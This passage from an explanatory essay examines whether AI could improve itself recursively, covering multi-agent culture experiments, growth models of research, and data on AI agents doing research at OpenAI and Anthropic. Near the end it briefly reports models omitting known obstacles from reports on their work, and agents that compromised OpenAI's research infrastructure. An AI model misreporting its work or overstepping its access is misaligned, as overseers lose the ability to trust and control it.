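In a simpler experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A hand-designed algorithm without a language model earned more when it could observe its peers, so their choices contained useful information. None of the three language models clearly benefited from this. When agents based on GPT-OSS-20B copied an option, 93% of the time it was better than the best one they had found themselves. But they soon settled on a few options and stopped looking for better ones. Researchers had found the same dilemma in theories of animal and human learning, where copying helps the individual but someone still has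 to make discoveries.

The timing of copying may explain part of the problem. GLM agents that had to spread four observations over the whole run finished 2.4 points higher than when they made all four early, because later in the run their peers had more often produced something worth copying. Even a rule that chose at random between copying and revising scored within about a point of solitary search and used roughly three-quarters fewer tokens, partly because it didn't have to test the skills it copied. *TerraLingua* also cites work in which groups of language models were most innovative when only some members were in contact, as seems to happen in human groups.

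These failures may therefore reflect poor decisions about when to copy, which training or better rules could improve. The groups were also tiny compared with a civilisation. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But those agents shared a goal, so this was more like a large research project than a society whose members pursue their own aims.

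Selecting which answers to keep may matter as much as the number of agents. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, set up a mixed population of small language models that solved mathematics problems and checked one another's answers. The system saved approved answers in a shared memory and then trained the models on them. Average scores rose 8.8 to 18.9 points above those of the original models, and peer checking contributed most to the accumulation. This comparison can't separate the benefit of a shared culture from that of additional training and computing. Answers are also unusually easy to check in mathematics.

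The training step in Zhuang's system changes the models' weights, so shared knowledge alters the learners directly, in a way that human culture can't within a generation. Yudkowsky's distinction between knowledge and the mind that accumulates it is therefore less clear for these models, although a model that has learned more mathematics hasn't necessarily become better at learning.

### Societies without a set task

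Human civilisation has no test to pass. In the *TerraLingua* simulation, agents gather food on a grid, reproduce, die, and leave written notes that others can read and edit. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy, and eventually to a detailed plan that used other agents' maps of food.

This resembles cumulative culture, but more elaborate plans aren't necessarily better. The researchers also used a language model to identify which notes descended from which, and it might mistake similar wording for ancestry. Comparing how well agents survived with and without the old notes would better test whether the notes contained useful knowledge.

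Software can preserve knowledge without permanent storage. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes three agents that had no memory between turns except messages and a shared text store that gradually decayed. The agents developed ways to manage the store, and they kept their shared writing coherent for longer than the decay alone would have allowed by repeatedly rewriting it, much as people preserve a story by retelling it. Preserving knowledge doesn't in itself improve it, but improvements can't accumulate unless they are preserved.

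Agents can also inherit something they couldn't have produced themselves. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents based on strong language models invented languages, some of which weaker models could learn but not create. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. But since a stronger model could invent such a language, passing it on to weaker models may not count as cumulative culture in the stricter sense.

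### A social intelligence explosion?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next intelligence explosion will come from societies of people and machines instead of a single mind improving itself. They use "intelligence explosion" loosely to mean any great jump in what minds can achieve together.

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people accumulate knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy later built some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. Language models continue this history because they learn from the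 record of human communication. AI agents can now copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues think progress will depend on organising agents well, with defined roles like those of a judge and jury, and with people taking part.

They also see a kind of society inside individual models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often produce something like a debate between several points of view. Training that rewards only correct answers makes this more common, and in their experiments, encouraging it made the models more accurate.

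That evidence partly undercuts their conclusion. If one model can argue with itself productively, a single program might get many of the benefits of a society without having one, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The historical argument also has a gap, because no earlier society could redesign its members' brains, so history can't show what would happen if one could. Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong", a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

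They report no measurements of knowledge accumulating among agents. The experiments of Jha and colleagues suggest that putting agents in contact isn't enough. This is compatible with the argument that agents need specialisation and structured disagreement, since the agents in those experiments had no assigned roles and all the members of a group used the same model.

The argument supports Chollet's claim that the important unit is larger than any one mind, but not his expectation that AI will not much change the pace of civilisation. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next society to be artificial. Such a society could copy its artificial members in minutes and give newcomers the complete records of their predecessors, so it could change much faster than ours even if it depended as much on shared knowledge.

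## When would a software loop sustain its own growth?

A population of programs could copy its best members in minutes, but whether its progress would keep accelerating also depends on how hard each improvement is to reach compared with the last. Charles Jones introduced a standard economic model of this problem in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Researchers have recently applied it to software that improves software.

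### The standard growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work of the same quality. Let R be the amount of research effort. In Jones's model, the rate of improvement is

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. It's positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the main effect of earlier researchers is to have used up the easy ideas.

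With a fixed number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if φ is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors φ is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research.

Now suppose that software does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

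dA/dt = k × A^(λ + φ),

where k is another constant. This has the same form as dy/dt = y^p, with λ + φ as the exponent p, so growth accelerates only if λ + φ is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before.

Here are two cases with φ = 0 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
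| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, which is an explosion in the mathematical sense. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) derive a general formula for the latest date at which such a process could become infinite, and show how limits on electrical power, memory and bandwidth can rule out such an explosion.

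In the second case, the software is about a thousand times as efficient after 30 years and is still improving, but at a slowing rate. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a passage that calls this a "software fizzle". Software progress could still accelerate if the supply of chips grew quickly enough, but the growing supply of chips would be sustaining that acceleration.

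A λ of 1.2 is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. But only the sum of the exponents matters here, so λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5 would give the same curve as in the first case. Progress could accelerate even if researchers got in one another's way, as long as their discoveries built on one another strongly enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour more than of intelligence. The chips run more and more researchers, but each is no cleverer than before. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

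However, the model may also overestimate what extra copies can do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder problems. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

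So λ might start fairly high for AI agents and fall as their numbers grow. If so, a model with a constant λ would predict lasting acceleration when the acceleration was only temporary.

### Computing power for experiments

The derivation also assumes that researchers need nothing except the chips they run on, but AI researchers use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models. Most of the rest went to experiments.

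Suppose research effort, R, depends equally on the number of researchers, L, and the computing power for experiments, E, so that R = √(L × E). If E is fixed, doubling the number of researchers increases R by only about 41%. The exponent in the growth equation changes from λ + φ to λ/2 + φ. In the first case, where λ = 1.2, the exponent is then 0.6, so each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the last, rather than 0.87 times.

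The limit is stricter if researchers can't replace experiments with careful thought at all. Once every chip reserved for experiments is busy, additional researchers can only wait, and R stops growing. Software progress would then keep accelerating only if φ were greater than 1 by itself.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing can replace each other. They looked at how laboratories' use of the two varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

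Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an experiment. With better software, an experiment of a given size needs less computing, so the same chips could run more experiments. But if researchers can trust only results tested on models nearly as large as the best current ones, each experiment may need more computing as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing to measure how each affects progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they'd progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

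A shortage of computing could also limit what a discovery is worth. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. An extreme version of this is the equation

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is the capability of a model and T is the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become, until someone provides more computing.

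But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress under growing T may therefore be a poor guide to what they could do if T were fixed.

Software can also contain bottlenecks. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. The spurts are most likely where AI can check its results easily, as when it makes a program run faster without changing what the program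 does.

Training data may be another bottleneck. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, an AI can write many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers it can verify. It's much harder to produce reliable training data this way for work that a computer can't check. An AI might therefore become extremely good at the parts of research that improve algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

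In reality, the supply of chips can grow, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more computing and data. This second loop might sustain acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but new chip factories and power stations take a long time to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower than the one in software.

### How long each round takes

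The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so any increase in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, a discovery helps only after someone has built it into a working system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the *generation time*. It may be seconds for an agent that rewrites its scaffold, months for a new method of training models, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology.

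Suppose every round takes six months. The first doubles A, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by 16. Growth is faster than exponential, and after two years A is 1,024 times as large as at the start. But A is still finite, because it has been multiplied by only four finite numbers. If rounds have some minimum length, A can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each round improves it.

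Ord proves that an explosion in the mathematical sense requires two things:

- The generation times have to add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year do this, since they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year do not, even though they also shrink towards zero.
- A has to grow beyond every finite level if the rounds continue for ever. Adding the same amount in every round is enough.

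Whether a software loop sustains its own growth depends on how fast its rounds shrink, however large or small the improvement in each round.

Training a model always takes some time, so the 7.7-year limit in the λ = 1.2 case shouldn't be taken literally. Ord thinks the most natural result of strong feedback is growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. He finds it plausible that progress would begin at its human pace and accelerate as software took over the slower steps. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress might continue exponentially at a much higher rate, then level off as the improvements ran out. Even without a mathematical explosion, research that went ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

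### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to one small extra improvement as it goes round the loop. He includes the laboratory's people and procedures in the system, along with its AI models. Three quantities determine the answer:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much the improvement would raise research productivity if the laboratory could make full use of it.
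- The operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment.
- The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, because it has used up an opportunity.

Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" is χa/σ. Like Yudkowsky's k, it has to be above 1 for a small gain to keep growing in later rounds.

Suppose that an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, that half of this gain survives, and that the next advance becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the effect dies away. If the laboratory got better at checking and adopting its AI's work, so that 80% of the gain survived, the number would rise to 1.2 and the effect would grow, even though the AI was no more capable.

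In the simplest version of the model, hiring more staff or buying more computing doesn't change the reproduction number. It makes the gains arrive faster, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. So rapid progress alone isn't evidence of self-amplification. *Iron Makes Iron* describes how METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and sceptics pointed out that the company's spending on computing was growing even faster.

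The delay in the loop also limits how fast amplification can be. If improvements take τ years to lead to better research, a small advantage can grow at a rate of at most ln(χa/σ)/τ per year. With a reproduction number χa/σ of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the advantage takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however many researchers the laboratory employs. Early self-amplification could therefore look much like ordinary progress.

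Amplification may also end. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without bound as a system approaches the limit of its current methods, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new method could raise that limit and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev illustrates this with thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence on an invented scale. Without feedback, the model reaches them after 24 and 96 years. If the reproduction number goes slightly above 1 and drops back before the first threshold, the model reaches them after about 13 and 25 years. Even if the number never reaches 1, feedback brings the second threshold forward to 74 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show what the model can do, so these are not forecasts, but they show that a loop can greatly shorten the time to a threshold without sustaining itself.

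His model also applies to groups of laboratories. Suppose that two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, so that one unit of improvement leads to another 0.7 units at the same laboratory, and that it also leads to 0.5 units at the other. A gain of one unit at both laboratories then leads to a further 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 units at each, so together they can sustain amplification that neither could sustain alone. In this sense, a research community might improve itself recursively even though none of its members does.

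### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The conclusions of these models depend on numbers that could be wrong. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the growth that an intelligence explosion would need. He is willing to assume that machines could reach something like human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

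Thorstad thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because so few things grow that way for long. He also gives examples of ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and Moore's law continued only because the industry spent far more on research. He says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so giving them to machines won't remove it.

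He is probably right about that, but the standard model already allows for it. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find relative to the progress already made, but software could still accelerate if each improvement added enough researchers to compensate. The semiconductor industry had no comparable loop, because a better transistor couldn't do the work of a semiconductor engineer.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore rules out acceleration only if it shows that they are too severe for this feedback to overcome.

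Thorstad could answer that φ may fall as a field matures. Even if software passed the test for the first three doublings, it might fail it after the tenth. The standard model can't exclude this, because it assumes constant exponents. Burtsev's model, in which research gets harder near a limit, has much the same result.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that any increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

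Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so his success is weak evidence about later returns. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer. These are good objections to Chalmers's example, but they are weaker against the standard model, in which the extra progress comes from running more researchers rather than from making each one more intelligent.

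Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, in areas including chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes the related point on its blog that if machines improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence, their progress would be barely faster than linear.

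But whether progress is linear depends on the unit. Elo ratings, which are used in chess and Go, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord explains. Every increase of a given number of points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither description is more correct, so the record in chess can't show whether the returns to intelligence diminish, and an AI company can't prove that intelligence is exploding by choosing a convenient scale.

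Thorstad's argument is strongest against confident predictions that acceleration would continue through many orders of magnitude, and weaker against the possibility of a shorter acceleration. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a model might be accurate for those ten doublings even if it failed soon afterwards.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of the trouble with units by asking how much a better model speeds up research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

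The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Their best guess is that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. In the standard model, the return equals λ/(1 − φ), so a return of 1 means λ + φ = 1. If that guess is right, and software did all its own research on fixed hardware, its progress would be on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, ignoring any shortage of computing power for experiments.

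The second number is how many points the index gains when algorithms improve. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is the percentage by which each point increases research effort, and it's the hardest to estimate. With the other two numbers fixed, it has to be at least 15% for the loop to sustain its own growth. At 15%, doubling efficiency is just enough to double research effort.

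Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a 9% gain per point, so doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%. A loop of that strength speeds up research but can't sustain acceleration.

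The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think it's probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, also self-reported. Putting these figures into the same calculation gives:

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How many times stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 |
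| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 |

In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. His estimate is much more pessimistic than the calculation based on Anthropic's figure, but it overlaps with the range from METR's survey. Naam expects AI to do AI research autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

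The other numbers are uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of developing a model. If the true figure were ten and research effort still tripled, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and the estimate of 9% would be high enough.

But it might be a mistake to change the figure for progress without also changing the figure for research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has also been growing much faster than before, part of the faster progress comes from that effort rather than from better returns.

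Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Passing the threshold would show only that growth was accelerating at that time. Ord stresses that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the process, including how short the rounds can become. Near the threshold, small measurement errors also lead to completely different forecasts. The present data are good enough to cast doubt on confident claims that a runaway has begun, but not to estimate how far away one is.

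### What the model implies for civilisation

For most of history, better tools and farming methods could feed more people, some of whom then invented further improvements. If the number of inventors grows in proportion to A, the equation is the same as for software that runs its own researchers.

The economist Michael Kremer applied a model of this kind to population over the last million years. As Ord describes it, Kremer found that population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, so growth accelerated as the population rose. His equations have the same kind of explosive solution as the case with λ = 1.2. Civilisation may therefore have met the condition for accelerating growth for a very long time, and the model doesn't require anyone's brain to improve.

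That growth didn't continue. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to new inventors at the same rate.

Jones's equation also describes what happens after that link breaks. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate of λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 0.7 and φ = 0, if effort grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.7% a year. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. This is close to what Chollet calls exponential friction.

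Civilisation could delay this by training a larger share of its people as scientists, or by using AI systems as additional researchers. Newly trained scientists are part of civilisation's own loop, although they would be an outside input to a single laboratory's loop.

The two loops may differ most in how long it takes to add a researcher. A society needs at least 20 years to raise and educate one, whereas a company with enough chips can start another copy of a program almost immediately. But the company may prefer to use those chips to serve paying customers. As with human population, better technology makes more researchers possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose to create them.

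## Do AI laboratories already show such a loop?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses some of its chips this way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the people did. Anthropic has published similar figures about Claude.

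If these agents help to build better agents, which then help even more, the companies may already have the beginnings of a self-improving loop. Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that some observers see AI's growing part in research at the leading companies as evidence that full automation is on the way. But most of the companies' figures measure how much work AI does. The strength of a loop depends on how much that work improves the next model, which is much harder to measure.

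### How much of the code does AI write?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The share depends on what counts as code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams, and that the average for merged code was more like 50%. Anthropic now says that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines. But different definitions could hardly explain a rise from a few per cent to 80%.

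Engineers are also producing more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 they had reached eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. A model might write 200 lines to do the same job that an engineer would have done in 80.

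Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would presumably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they were worth less to it than that.

Asking staff how much AI helps them avoids the trouble with counting lines of code, but to answer well, people have to imagine doing their present job without tools they now use every day. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

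METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it.

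### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose engineers take 20 working days to make one improvement to a model. They spend eight days writing code, four reviewing it, and eight running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the project takes 13 days, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast even though the writing is eight times as fast. If there is also more code to check, and reviewing takes seven days instead of four, the project takes 16 days and is only 1.25 times as fast.

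Yudkowsky's imaginary fast-thinking researchers faced the same limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already reached this limit, because human review has become a bottleneck. It has tried to speed up review with an automated reviewer, also based on Claude. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. Human engineers had missed those bugs.

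Running experiments is more central to research than writing code. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but their available computing power had also grown significantly. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and runs twice as many experiments, its agents may have contributed nothing to the increase.

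The figure of 3.1 days is also hard to interpret. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person could do in one adds a full day to the total. If four agents work on the same bug and three fail, the time of all four counts. But if an agent did a week of a person's work in an hour, the figure would greatly understate the human work replaced.

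OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these measures might suggest. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

Anthropic is more optimistic. It argues that "compounding acceleration" would occur even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

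If choosing directions is 5% of the work and Claude does everything else instantly, people become 20 times as productive. That is a large gain, but a later version of Claude could not increase it without helping with the remaining 5%. Perhaps it would help, since researchers who get results sooner may find it easier to decide what to try next. But Claude would then be contributing to the choice of direction, contrary to the argument's premise that it doesn't need to.

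### How much research can agents do?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's agents became more successful at researchers' tasks between January and July, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Like EURISKO's victories at *Traveller*, these successes were partly the work of the person guiding the program.

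Anthropic uses a stricter standard, counting a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

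The success rate depends on how a Claude model classified the sessions. Engineers may also have learned which problems to give Claude and how to describe them. Even so, a crashed training job delays work on the next model, so an agent that can repair the job contributes directly to its own successor.

Claude has also carried out a whole research project within limits that people set. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

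Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments themselves and shared their findings with one another.

This is much closer to research than making a given program run faster is. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. That last limitation matters for a loop because the next Claude will be a model of that size, and a discovery that works only on smaller models won't improve it.

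Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

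The test favoured the models because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview did better than the researcher on 64% of poor decisions and 20% of strong ones, it would do better on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that models are developing better judgement, since both models faced the same moments.

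### A "High" rating for self-improvement

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the company's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol falls below it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report OpenAI published with the models, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Astra's rating unsurprising and credits the company for admitting it.

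Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reached High in this category if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Fully automated AI research belonged to the next level, Critical. If OpenAI still uses these definitions, the rating means that Astra could be an excellent assistant. It isn't a finding that Astra improves itself, although the category's name suggests this. The rating also doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI is making progress, or whether Astra's successor will be a better assistant because of Astra's work.

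The same safety report found that both new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This could make such an assistant less useful, because researchers who can't rely on its reports have to check more of the work themselves, and checking is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Who decides what to work on?

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) assessed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They accept that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. A company could have a more capable system that it hasn't disclosed, though the companies' own accounts match RAND's findings. OpenAI says people still set its research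 priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by stage of research. Every kind of work had increased since January, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because planning takes few words. Someone can cancel a project in one sentence, while carrying out the project may take thousands of lines of code. Even if agents made all of OpenAI's important decisions, planning might still be a tiny share of what they wrote.

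Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* uses the term loosely, to mean AI systems increasingly helping to improve their successors. Nothing in RAND's assessment contradicts that, because its finding is about the stricter idea of a system that doesn't need human direction.

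### What is improving itself?

The self-improving system could be the line of models, the laboratory, or the civilisation around it, but not a single copy of Claude or GPT-6, because no copy is rewriting itself here. Choosing among the three requires knowing what each new model still gets from outside.

People supply most of the direction and can also stop the process. By 20 July 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing more hours of work than the researchers, but the researchers' managers still decided whether that work continued. That day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training used. It also paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

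Chips are a second outside input, and OpenAI's experience in August suggests that they are scarce. New security rules restricted work on Astra from 7 August. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to training and experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other work waiting for chips. Anthropic likewise has more new ideas than it can pursue. A language model can't expand chip manufacturing or the electricity grid by rewriting its training code, and Anthropic says that either might turn out to limit progress more than intelligence does.

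By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the money still has to come from customers or investors. Spending has also grown very fast, since the median researcher made only modest use of agents in January. An acceleration that depends on this growth in spending isn't self-sustaining, even if software does most of the additional work.

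A language model learns first from human writing and later partly from problems that other models wrote. People also set many of the standards for success, such as the scoring rules for Anthropic's research agents.

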